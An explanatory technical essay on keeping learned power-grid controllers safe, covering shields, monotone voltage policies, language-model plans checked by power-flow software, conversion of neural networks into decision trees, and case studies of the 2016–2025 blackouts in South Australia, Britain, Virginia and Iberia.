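| Test feeder | Straight-line rule: average steps to recover | Monotone network: average steps to recover | Unrestricted DRL: average steps to recover | Unrestricted DRL: scenarios without full recovery |
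|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

In an earlier version of the paper, the monotone network brought the controlled buses back into the band in every scenario. In the final version, Feng and colleagues report that the network recovered 21.5 percent faster on average than the straight-line rule, and that its cost was more than 25 percent lower.

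The restricted policy also takes more steps. On the three-phase feeders, the unrestricted policy needed only about 5 or 6 in the scenarios it managed. Feng and colleagues see this as a trade-off between stability and flexibility. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the scenarios that an unreliable policy manages are likely to be the easier ones.

The theorem guarantees less than a shield does. It guarantees that the voltage will eventually return to the band, but not that it will do so within a set time or that it will never leave. It covers only buses that have a controller. The proof relies on a linear approximation, although the simulations used the full equations. Its model also puts no limit on a device's reactive power, whereas Zhu and Liu's proof includes one.

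For frequency, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) similarly proves that a grid returns to its operating point after small disturbances if each controller's response increases with the local frequency deviation. This stability guarantee holds whichever grid the controllers trained on, although that grid affects how well they perform.

### Why penalties and average limits are weaker

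The simplest way to discourage unsafe actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but an agent will still take an unsafe action when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Brorholt and colleagues tested this approach on the line of ten cars, using a standard multi-agent DRL algorithm and no shield. They chose the penalty by doubling it until safety began to get worse. The best policy scored 16,854 (lower is better), compared with 26,435 for their shielded agents, by driving very close to the car in front and risking a crash. A significant number of violations remained across the training runs.

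Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a limit. The usual form is

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(t) ] ≤ ξ

where r is the reward, c is the cost of a violation, ξ is the permitted total and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The E stands for an average over everything that might happen, which is where the weakness lies. Suppose that c is 1 for every five-minute step with a voltage outside its band, and that the limit is an average of one such step per day. Ignoring γ, a policy can meet this limit by running the grid perfectly for 99 days and leaving the voltage out of bounds for more than eight hours on the hundredth.

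Engineers can tighten the limit by applying it to every step instead of the total, or by requiring it to hold with certainty instead of on average. According to Jin's (2025) survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, limiting the average total is acceptable for battery wear or carbon emissions, but grid frequency and the restoration of power after a blackout need a limit that holds with certainty at every step. This stricter limit makes policies more conservative and harder to compute.

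A limit on the average of c only weakly constrains its value at individual steps. If c is never negative, limiting its average to a thousandth of the acceptable value guarantees only that the chance of exceeding that value is at most one in a thousand.

Many of these algorithms treat the limit as a penalty. The training program raises the penalty's weight while the average is too high and lowers it once the average is acceptable. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods need careful tuning, and that one of them can oscillate if the penalties are badly adjusted. These methods also do not block bad actions after training. Penalties are more useful when combined with a shield, because they train the policy to avoid risky actions while the shield enforces the limit.

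### Language models behind a check

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also propose control actions. No one can prove that such a model will produce a sound plan for a grid, but a conventional power-flow program can calculate what a given plan would do.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle. One component lists the voltages and line loads outside their limits. A language model then proposes a sequence of actions. It is instructed to try switching lines first, then batteries, and to cut consumption only as a last resort. The system carries out the plan on a copy of the grid, and a power-flow program calculates the result. A separate component accepts the plan if it has solved the problems without causing new ones. If the plan has made no progress, the system restores the copy and the language model tries again.

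The researchers tried six language models on small test grids with up to 69 buses and as many as 29 simultaneous violations. Four models solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63 and 44 percent. The fastest model needed less than 6 seconds on average, and the two largest more than 16. These times are short enough to relieve many overloaded lines but much too long to stop a collapse like the one in Spain and Portugal. The small models' low scores also show that the check can reject a bad plan but can't supply a good one, so the grid keeps its original problem until somebody finds one.

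Zhang and colleagues compared the language models only with each other and left a comparison with conventional optimisation for later, so the test doesn't show that language models are better than existing methods. Some plans relied on placing batteries at new buses, which an operator could hardly do during an emergency. The check is weaker than a shield because it tests the grid as the plan leaves it, without calculating whether the grid could stay safe through whatever happens next, so an accepted plan could still break N-1 security.

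*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more strictly. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto any that would break a hard limit, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. Language models only translate people's intentions into a formal language and help them review evidence. Grosvenor and colleagues object to using a second language model as the judge because it may share the first one's blind spots.

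MSBAI, a company in Los Angeles, makes GURU and took the measurements itself. The strongest results are for simulations of airflow around aircraft. On aircraft shapes the system hadn't seen before, the share of simulations that reached a usable solution rose from less than 1 percent to 74 percent, in 100 cases with one attempt each. In a test without the rules layer, one measure of simulation quality was 13 percentage points lower. The other applications include satellite tracking, air traffic and nuclear reactors, where parts of the system are still research goals. None of them is power-grid control. The results support the division of labour in engineering software, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on a live grid.

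### Conservatism and the cost of the model

Every restriction rules out some harmless actions. The drone with a risk threshold of zero flew a long detour, and the best unshielded cars had a cost 36 percent lower than the shielded ones. The 36 percent figure exaggerates the loss, because the unshielded policy came from the luckiest of several training runs, was trained with a different learning method, and risked crashes. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents did better, reaching a cost of 172 compared with 291 for the best agents trained with penalties. A shield can improve performance when avoiding danger is the hardest part of the task, because the agent no longer has to learn to do it.

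Engineers can also make the restriction less conservative. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) guarantees stability by limiting how steeply each voltage controller may respond. Optimising these limits, instead of applying the same one everywhere, reduced the average cost by about 5 percent, to about 18 percent below that of the best linear rule.

The more serious objection is the work needed to build the model. A shield needs a description of everything that could follow each action, and it can't protect against a danger that the description leaves out. A critic might add that engineers with such a good model could use it to calculate the best policy without any learning. Könighofer and colleagues answer that safety usually depends on far fewer quantities than performance does. The tank's shield needs only the water level and the state of the pump, while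 the cheapest pumping schedule also depends on electricity prices, the weather and the habits of thousands of consumers. This answer is convincing for a tank but less convincing for a transmission grid, where the safety of one switching action can depend on the load on every line nearby.

Another option is to learn part of the model. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to recognise which facts hold in a situation, such as which numbers are already in an image of a Sudoku puzzle. A logical component then blocks the actions that those facts rule out. The only feedback the network needs is whether a step broke a rule, although people still have to write the rules. In four test domains, the method substantially reduced violations during training and helped the agents learn faster. It didn't eliminate violations, because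 the system learns partly from breaking rules and can misread a situation. The method therefore saves work but doesn't provide the guarantee that was the main reason for using a shield.

Monotone voltage policies largely avoid the problem, because the most important half of their condition needs no model of the particular grid. This works only because more reactive power always raises the voltage on the feeders that the theorem covers. Opening a line has no such fixed effect, since it can relieve one overload and cause another. A learning agent that switches lines therefore still needs a model to predict the effect of each switch.

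## Combining them by checking the learned policy after training

Engineers can also let an agent learn without restrictions such as shields or monotone networks, then examine the learned policy before they install it. They convert the trained network into a form that people can read or a computer can verify, and retrain or reject the network if they find a fault. The conversion is possible because the most common kind of neural network is equivalent to a list of if-then rules, although the list may be extremely long.

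### From neurons to rules

Many policies consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). A unit is off when z is zero or less, so that it outputs 0, and on otherwise, so that it outputs z. For a given set of on units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear formula in its inputs. That formula can change only where a unit switches on or off.

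A ReLU network therefore divides the possible inputs into regions with flat boundaries and applies one linear formula in each. A decision tree can do exactly the same if it tests whether z is above 0 for one unit after another, then applies the formula at the end of the path.

A policy with two hidden units is small enough to convert by hand. Its only input is the voltage V at a bus, and it sets the reactive power q that a device injects (or draws, if q is negative):

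h₁ = max(0, V − 1.02)

h₂ = max(0, V − 1.08)

q = −2h₁ + 5h₂

The two units have four on/off combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | V ≤ 1.02 | q = 0 |
| on | off | 1.02 < V ≤ 1.08 | q = −2(V − 1.02) |
| on | on | V > 1.08 | q = 3V − 3.36 |
| off | on | V ≤ 1.02 and V > 1.08 | impossible |

No voltage can be below 1.02 and above 1.08, so the tree has only three leaves. Between 1.02 and 1.08 the policy is sensible, because the device draws more reactive power as the voltage rises. Above 1.08 it wrongly draws less as the voltage rises, falling from 0.12 at 1.08 pu to 0.06 at 1.10, and above 1.12 it injects reactive power, which pushes an excessive voltage higher. An agent that rarely saw such voltages in training could learn this rule with almost no loss of reward, and a test that stayed below 1.08 would miss it. Anyone who knows how reactive power works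 can spot the error in the table.

### How NN2EQCDT builds the tree

Larger networks have too many combinations to list. The hybrid agent that Veith and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 16 units, which makes 2³², or about 4.3 billion. NN2EQCDT, an algorithm from Oldenburg, discards impossible combinations while it builds the tree. Logemann (2023), in *Explainability of power grid attack strategies learned by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presented the original version, and Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, extended it. The algorithm works as follows:

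1. Start with the first hidden layer. Each unit supplies a condition of the form "this weighted sum of the inputs is above 0", and the tree branches on whether it holds.
2. Before adding a branch, check whether any input could meet all the conditions on that path, as well as the known limits on the inputs. If none could, drop the branch and everything that would have grown from it.
3. On each remaining path, it is now settled which units are on. Set the contribution of the others to zero and combine the weights of the first two layers. The conditions of the second layer then become conditions on the original inputs.
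4. Repeat this for every further layer, and write the linear formula for the output at the end of each path.
5. Remove any condition that has the same answer for every input that can reach it.

The check in step 2 is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The original version used a slower, more general logic solver.

The resulting tree gives exactly the same output as the network. Other methods build a tree from recordings of an agent's behaviour, which Logemann and Veith point out can cover only what the agent has done so far. An exact tree also contains the responses the agent has not yet used. Logemann applied the algorithm to an attacker trained on a simulated grid, and concluded that it can ensure a policy has learned no "unknown unknown strategies". This is true in that the tree contains every response, but someone still has to recognise the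 harmful ones, which is easy with three leaves and much harder with thousands.

### A grid controller with two regions

Logemann and Veith tried the method on a simple learned controller for the same CIGRÉ medium-voltage grid that the hybrid agent ran on. The controller read the voltages at ten buses and set the active and reactive power of the solar inverters at one of those buses. They do not give the number of hidden units, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the algorithm compressed the network.

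The conversion produced two regions, and almost all the simulated data fell into one of them, so the policy nearly always amounted to two linear formulas with ten weights each. In the formula for reactive power, the largest weight (0.019) was for the inverters' own bus. Zhu and Liu's rule also relies on the voltage at the device's own bus. The next largest weight (0.018) was for a bus close to the transformer that feeds the network, where a change affects all the buses downstream. Logemann and Veith conclude that the agent had learned something about the layout of the grid.

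This reading is plausible but not well supported. A third bus had the same weight of 0.018, and Logemann and Veith note that the voltages at all the buses rose and fell together. When inputs move together, training can distribute the weights among them in many ways with nearly the same result. The weights also largely cancel out, so if every voltage rises by 0.05 pu, the network's raw output for reactive power changes by only 0.0015. Both set-points stayed within a range of about 1 percent over the two days that Logemann and Veith plot, and a policy this close to constant is easy for any method to explain.

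The analysis also covered only the range of voltages the agent had met in simulation. This kept the tree small but lost part of the advantage of an exact conversion. In the two-unit example, limiting V to 1.08 and below would have left the one faulty rule out of the tree.

Even a single region can be hard to picture when it has ten dimensions and slanted boundaries. Logemann and Veith therefore calculate the largest box that fits inside it, which gives a separate interval for each voltage. In their two-dimensional illustration, the box fills 59 percent of the region, so an engineer who reads only the intervals misses the other 41 percent. They also draw a graph that connects neighbouring regions and marks where the formula changes sharply between them. These boundaries matter because a tiny change in voltage there could make the controller behave quite differently.

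### How quickly the trees grow

Pruning works best when a policy has few inputs. A single layer of 16 units has 65,536 on/off combinations, but with two inputs, at most 137 of them are possible. With ten inputs, as in the grid experiment, up to 58,651 are possible, so there may be little to prune. A controller for a whole region would take hundreds of measurements as inputs.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, proved an upper limit on the size of the tree for networks that choose from a list of actions. For a given number of inputs, outputs and layers, the limit grows as a power of the layers' width, whereas the limits for earlier exact conversions grew exponentially. But the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so in a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies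 the limit by 256 if there are four inputs and by about a million if there are ten. Actual trees can be much smaller than the limit, as the one with two regions was.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer algorithm, RENTT, which extends exact conversion to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. The paper reports that RENTT is efficient in time and memory, but that large networks and image tasks can still be too demanding for it. If a network's activation functions are curved rather than made of straight pieces, the conversion is only approximate, and the number of regions may become unmanageable.

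Monke and colleagues also accept that an exact tree may be too complex to understand, since each condition can combine all the inputs. They use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to a decision. Popular explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME gave different results, and where the correct answer was known, only RENTT matched it. A control room using one of these tools to explain an agent's action could therefore get a plausible but wrong explanation.

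| | Logemann and Veith | Chang and colleagues | Monke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | ReLU networks with continuous outputs | ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions | Also convolutional and recurrent networks, and other piecewise linear units |
| Purpose of the tree | Reading a policy | Faster verification | Measuring the influence of each input |
| Tests | A toy driving task and one grid controller | Two toy control tasks | Classification and regression tasks |

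### Why a readable policy can still be unsafe

A tree describes how the agent will respond to each measurement, but not how the grid will then react. Suppose an engineer repairs the two-unit policy by deleting its third rule and applying the second to all voltages above 1.02. On the one-bus grid, where V = 1 + Xq + d, a disturbance d of 0.05 first raises the voltage to 1.05. If X is 0.4, the voltage then moves to 1.026 and 1.045, and settles near 1.037. If the loss of a parallel line doubles X to 0.8, the voltage alternates between 1.05 and 1.002 forever. The policy looks equally reasonable in both cases because X is a property of the grid and isn't in the tree.

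To prove something about the controller and the grid together, engineers have to give a verification program a model of both. Chang and colleagues tested whether a tree makes such proofs easier. They used two standard toy tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The program had to prove that the controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range.

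The most direct method describes all the time steps in one logical formula, with a copy of the controller for each step. Even for a car controller with a single hidden unit, this took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) once the task was longer than 38 steps. With the equivalent tree, the method worked for up to 64 steps. For the pole, it failed beyond ten steps with every controller. At one decision per second, 64 steps would cover about a minute of grid operation.

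A second method advances one or two steps at a time. It draws a box around all the states the system could have reached and starts the next calculation from that box. It handled 200 steps for the car and 25 for the pole. With trees, it ran up to 21 times faster than with the original networks for the car, and up to twice as fast for the pole. However, each box includes some states that the system can't reach. These errors add up, and the program may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

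The speed-up is useful because the agent can keep using the fast network while engineers verify the equivalent tree. But a national grid has far more state variables than the car, which has two, or the pole, which has four, and its dynamics, unlike theirs, are not known exactly.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, attribute inaccurate verification largely to training a network first and converting it afterwards. They therefore start with a network equivalent to a set of easily verified linear policies, and then train it. This restricts which networks can be trained, and makes the method more like Feng and colleagues' monotone policies.

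### What happens when the agent keeps learning

If an agent keeps learning in service, engineers need to know which changes would invalidate a proof about its policy. Gordon studied this in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, before deep reinforcement learning existed, for agents whose plans are finite-state machines. Such a plan has a limited number of states, and a condition that allows each transition between them.

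Gordon considered one kind of safety requirement, that something never happens, and one kind of liveness requirement, that one event eventually follows another. The effect of a learning step depends on how it changes the plan:

| Learning step | "Never" requirements | "Eventually" requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | preserved | preserved |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | may fail | may fail |
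| Move a condition to another transition without making any new state or action reachable | preserved | may fail |

Deleting is safe because it can only remove possible action sequences, so if every sequence met the requirement before, the remaining ones still do. The agent must check that some sequences are left, because a plan that permits none meets every requirement but is useless.

The single-track bridge shows why moving a condition is riskier. Suppose a signal turns from red to green when the bridge is free. If learning moves the condition "the bridge is free" to the transition from red back to red, the trains still can't collide, but neither ever crosses.

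After a step that might break a requirement, the agent has to verify its plan again. Gordon developed methods that recheck only what the step could have affected, and one of them was up to half a billion times faster than verifying from scratch. Gordon wanted this speed partly for use in power and telecommunications networks. By Gordon's account, AT&T used its own generators in 1991 to help New York's overloaded utilities, lost power itself, and set off a communications failure that halted air travel across the country. People made that decision, but Gordon expected software agents to make such adaptations in the future and wanted them to check the consequences first.

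These results do not carry over directly to neural networks. An ordinary training step changes many weights at once, which can move the boundaries of many regions and change the formulas inside them. It is rarely a pure deletion, so engineers would have to assume that any update may break any requirement and verify the policy again after each update. The monotone voltage policy is an exception because its stability proof still holds after updates.

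The University of Oldenburg group uses extracted rules for a more modest purpose: to detect catastrophic forgetting. Its page about *Adversarial Resilience Learning* describes a cycle in which the agent turns what it has learned into rules, stores them in a repository, and then compares its current network's decisions with the stored rules. If they differ, the agent can retrain the network on the old data, which the team calls rehearsal.

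For example, the agent might have stored the rule q = −2(V − 1.02) in summer, which draws 0.08 at 1.06 pu. If the network draws nothing at that voltage after a winter of training, the agent has probably forgotten how to handle the solar peak, and it goes through the summer cases again. The stored rules allow the loss to be detected before the voltage rises the next summer.

A difference may also arise without forgetting, because the network has found a better response or a new cable has made the old rule wrong. In both cases, rehearsal would train the agent back towards a worse policy. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that was already present when the agent stored the rule.

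The university reports that the combination makes learning much faster and the results reliable, but it gives no measurements. The experiment in *Imitation Game* used no extracted rules. A convincing test would be to train an agent on summer conditions and then on winter conditions, with and without rehearsal, and measure its summer performance afterward.

### Checking a team of agents

Several agents can each follow sensible rules and still interfere with one another, so engineers also have to check them together. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) does this without converting the networks into trees. It treats the whole team as a single agent whose action combines all the individual actions. Starting from the initial state, the program computes each network's action, adds the states that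 could follow, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. A model checker then calculates the probability of any event of interest.

This saves a lot of work because the program ignores actions the trained agents would never take. In a simulated factory with four machines, the full model had 10.3 million states and about 2 billion transitions, and a conventional model checker ran out of memory after 22 minutes. Fewer than 12,000 states were reachable under the trained policies. Calculating the probability that the agents would finish all their jobs took about two hours and twenty minutes.

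That probability was only 58 percent, and the agents had a 22 percent chance of a collision, in which two machines work on the same job at once. Gross and colleagues weren't trying to train good agents, so these figures aren't evidence against learning. They do show that verifying a policy doesn't make it safe. The check found serious faults, but someone would then have had to retrain the agents and check them again.

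In a small railway with three trains, the trained agents had a 99 percent chance of getting all the trains to their destinations and no chance of a crash. Gross and colleagues then let an attacker slightly falsify what each agent observed. The chance that the trains would not all arrive rose from 1 to 10 percent, while the chance of a crash stayed at zero. Adding a second neural network to correct each agent's observations brought the chance of failure back to 1 percent. The model checker could verify these extra networks along with the agents, which matters because a network that corrects observations can also make mistakes.

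Team size limits the method. In a standard puzzle in which neighbours around a table share forks, it handled 18 agents, but with 19 the model was too large to load. If each agent has two possible actions, 18 agents have 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, joint actions in every state. Eighteen agents might be enough for the signals along one street or the devices on a short feeder, but not for the millions of devices that Britain expects to connect.

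The program also needs a formal model of the environment with a finite number of states, so engineers would have to divide continuous quantities such as voltage into intervals. They must also supply the model's probabilities. In the railway model, a train has a 5 percent chance of malfunctioning at each step, and a malfunction makes it stop. The finding of no crashes therefore covers trains that stop unexpectedly, but not trains whose brakes fail.

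## Do designed systems fail when their assumptions break?

In four well-documented incidents, grid equipment behaved in ways that operators had not planned for, and designed controls failed to contain the disturbance or made it worse. In most of these cases, though, someone already knew that the equipment could behave this way.

The four grids relied on thousands of separate devices, such as relays and inverters, each following its own fixed rule, rather than on a designed agent system like COHDA. These devices have a long record in real emergencies, which makes them the best available test of designed control. But they lack a proof about all the devices together, which is what supporters of designed agent systems value most.

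### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, power on the European grid began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France calmed two episodes, the second of which ended at 12:22, by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. As Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains, these measures worked but also raised voltages, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The collapse took less than 90 seconds:

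| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise. Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces start to disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Generators in Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
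| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they drew reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that produced 100 MW and drew 20 units of reactive power would draw only 10 when its output halved, even if the voltage was already too high. Every plant that reduced output or disconnected therefore raised the voltage for the others. Zhu and Liu's rule would have made a plant draw more reactive power when the voltage was too high.

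The last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which cuts off consumers when frequency falls. It worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that a collapse would begin with a shortage of generation. In this case, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and cutting off consumers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event as the first blackout of its kind.

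Two assumptions failed: that voltage would change slowly enough for people to correct it, and that generators would stay connected while they did. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by the Spanish energy regulator CNMC, traces the older approach to a grid of large conventional plants with predictable voltages. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected well below those limits. Modern Power Systems reports that the Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its high-voltage side was only 417.9 kV.

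The weakness was already known. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The regulator took almost five years to approve the rule that would change this. El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that Joan Groizard, Spain's secretary of state for energy, blamed the delay on resistance from companies. Groizard also conceded there had been no great urgency, because nobody imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country.

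Legal responsibility for the blackout remains undecided. CNMC (2026) found signs of long-running rule violations and began proceedings against companies, but stressed that these do not establish who caused the blackout. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that CNMC had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, by 3 December 2026. The three most serious cases include one against Redeia, the grid operator's parent company.

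### South Australia, 28 September 2016

A minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2016) that a storm caused five line faults within 88 seconds, which produced six voltage disturbances. Nine wind farms kept running through the first few dips, then cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Power rushed in from neighbouring Victoria to fill the gap and overloaded the main connecting line, which tripped within a second. The whole state lost power at 4:18 pm.

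The wind farms had stopped because their control software let the turbines ride through only a set number of voltage dips before shutting them down to protect them. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) describes this limit as a previously unknown setting. Whoever programmed it must have known about it, but the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which ran the grid, had planned without it. AEMO had wrongly assumed that a turbine that survives one dip will survive several in a row.

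AGL, which ran some of the wind farms, states that its turbines rode through at least three faults and performed in line with their design, the official performance standards and their licences. Within weeks, AEMO (2016) reported that several farms had changed their settings to ride through more disturbances. The speed of this change suggests that the old limit was a cautious choice and that the turbines could withstand more.

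Coal and gas generators in South Australia have also failed to ride through voltage disturbances because of complex control software, so wind power was not the common factor in the state's grid emergencies. A minister quoted the head of AEMO, the market operator, who listed earlier events involving these generators in 2003 and 2004 and a near miss in March 2017 (Parliament of South Australia, 2017).

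### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Shortly before 5 p.m., lightning struck a transmission line. Protection systems cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, and the line returned to normal after about 20 seconds. About 500 MW of small local generation disconnected, which National Grid ESO (2020), then the system operator, considers normal for a lightning strike. But two large power stations also reduced their supply within seconds of each other. TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* gives the losses as 737 MW at the Hornsea offshore wind farm and 641 MW at the Little Barford gas plant.

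The grid lost almost 1,900 MW in all but had only 1,000 MW of automatic backup. Frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and load shedding cut off more than a million consumers. Unlike in Spain, load shedding stopped the collapse, because engineers had designed it for this kind of emergency.

The failed assumption was that one lightning strike would not disable two large power stations. N-1 security covers the loss of either station, but not the loss of both from a common cause. The operator's interim report, which AOL (2019) quotes, called the event "extremely rare and unexpected".

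That description fits Hornsea best. Richard Black of the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, quoted in Smeeton's *Comment on National Grid power cut report*, attributes the wind farm's failure to an unanticipated effect in its control system, and Little Barford's to two separate faults. The description fits the small generators less well. Many disconnected through loss-of-mains protection, which shuts a generator down when it appears to have lost its link to the main grid. A national programme to change the protection settings already existed, and Current± (2019) reports that the operator suggested reviewing its timescale.

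The disturbance also spread to the railways. Some commuter trains shut themselves down when the grid frequency dropped below 49 hertz, and a number of them could not restart without a technician. Passengers were stranded for hours, although the frequency was low for only minutes. Ofgem, the energy regulator, cites the rail regulator's finding that software flaws on the trains prolonged the delays.

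### Virginia, 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried to switch it back on, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, and with three attempts at each end of the line, the grid had six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lowered local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for less than a tenth of a second.

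The grid then lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres that had switched to their own backup power. The *Incident Review* from NERC, the body that sets North American grid reliability standards, found that about 1,260 MW dropped off at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first. According to the data centres' owners, many facilities count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. A NERC presentation (2025) also describes this three-dip rule.

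Nobody was blacked out. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 1.07 per unit, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it. But planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation, not of demand. They had assumed that large consumers would stay connected through a fault that protection cleared correctly. The data centres' owners knew this assumption was wrong, but the grid operators did not.

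Ignorance of the problem cannot explain the losses that followed NERC's January 2025 review. PJM, which operates the regional grid, lists a second loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, 2,970 MW of demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage drove more data centres onto backup power. The total was about 3,800 MW, the largest loss of this kind PJM has had. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, expects minimum requirements for riding through voltage dips to enter the reliability standards only in 2027.

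### How correct devices fail together

The 2024 incident in Virginia is the clearest case of a collective failure. Every device except the broken arrestor did what its designers intended. It is sensible for line equipment to try repeatedly to restore a line, because this often works, and for a data centre to leave an unreliable supply after three dips. Together, these two rules turned one broken part into the loss of more than a gigawatt of demand. If the line equipment had waited a minute after the second dip, a typical dip counter would not have reached three.

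High voltage can spread through a grid in a similar way. Suppose ten solar plants each draw enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 0.01 pu. Their protection trips at 1.100, 1.105, 1.110 and so on, up to 1.145 pu. A disturbance lifts the voltage to exactly 1.100:

1. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 1.11.
2. That trips the next two plants, and the voltage rises to 1.13.
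3. Four more disconnect, and it reaches 1.17.
4. The last three disconnect, and it ends at 1.20.

If all ten plants had stayed connected, the voltage would have remained at 1.10. If their thresholds had been 0.02 apart, only the first plant would have disconnected, because the voltage would have risen only to 1.11, below the next plant's threshold of 1.12. Whether a cascade occurs therefore depends on the spacing of the thresholds, which no single owner chooses and which can't be found by testing one plant.

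The Iberian blackout followed this pattern, except that some devices were not working correctly. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings departed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Power Magazine adds that some plants tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Supporters of designed agent systems can reply that these failures came from too little design, because analysing the devices as one system and attempting a proof would have exposed the dip counters and the narrow margins. They are right about the mathematics, since the cascade above takes only a few lines to calculate. The reply is less convincing in practice, because the analysis needs every owner's settings, and the operators in South Australia and Virginia did not know that the decisive settings existed.

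### Who knew beforehand

| Incident | Assumption that failed | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Voltage changes slowly, and generators stay connected while people correct it | Authorities and companies knew that voltage control was weak, but did not expect a blackout |
| South Australia, 2016 | A turbine that survives one dip survives several | Whoever programmed the turbines, but not the grid operator |
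| Great Britain, 2019: large power stations | One lightning strike does not disable two of them | Apparently nobody |
| Great Britain, 2019: small generators | The backup can cover their loss along with any other | The industry, which had begun to change the settings |
| Virginia, 2024 | Large consumers stay connected through a cleared fault | Data-centre owners, but not the grid operator |
| Virginia, 2026 | The same | Everyone concerned |

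Only Hornsea comes close to an unknown unknown, and even there the unexpected behaviour came from a control system that engineers had built and could examine. This sorting involves some judgement, because investigators who know the outcome can pick out a warning that would have been one of hundreds beforehand. People can also know that voltage control is weak without foreseeing a cascade.

The record supports only half of the critics' claim. Designed controls did fail when events left their assumed conditions, but the missing knowledge was usually in a settings file, a stalled regulation or another company's manual, and someone could have added it to those conditions. Even after someone found it, it did not always spread widely. South Australia's wind farms revealed the danger of voltage-dip counters in 2016, yet the same kind of counter, this time on the consumers' side, surprised grid operators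 in Virginia eight years later.

### What a learning agent could have done

In Spain, an agent would have had enough time to act. Voltages rose for 57 seconds before the Granada transformer tripped, and the generators began to fall out of step 22 seconds later. The University of Oldenburg emphasises that this is too short for people facing a flood of alarms, but a trained network can choose an action in a fraction of a second.

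A learning agent would have had little equipment it could control. The grid's shunt reactors, large coils that draw reactive power, were the obvious tool, and about 42 percent of their capacity was unused at 12:32. But staff had to decide on each one and connect it manually. Most wind and solar plants could not help while they ran at a fixed power factor. With automatic switches, a learning agent might have prevented the cascade, since the expert panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented it. A written rule that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a threshold could have used the same switches, and the panel recommends automatic control of this kind.

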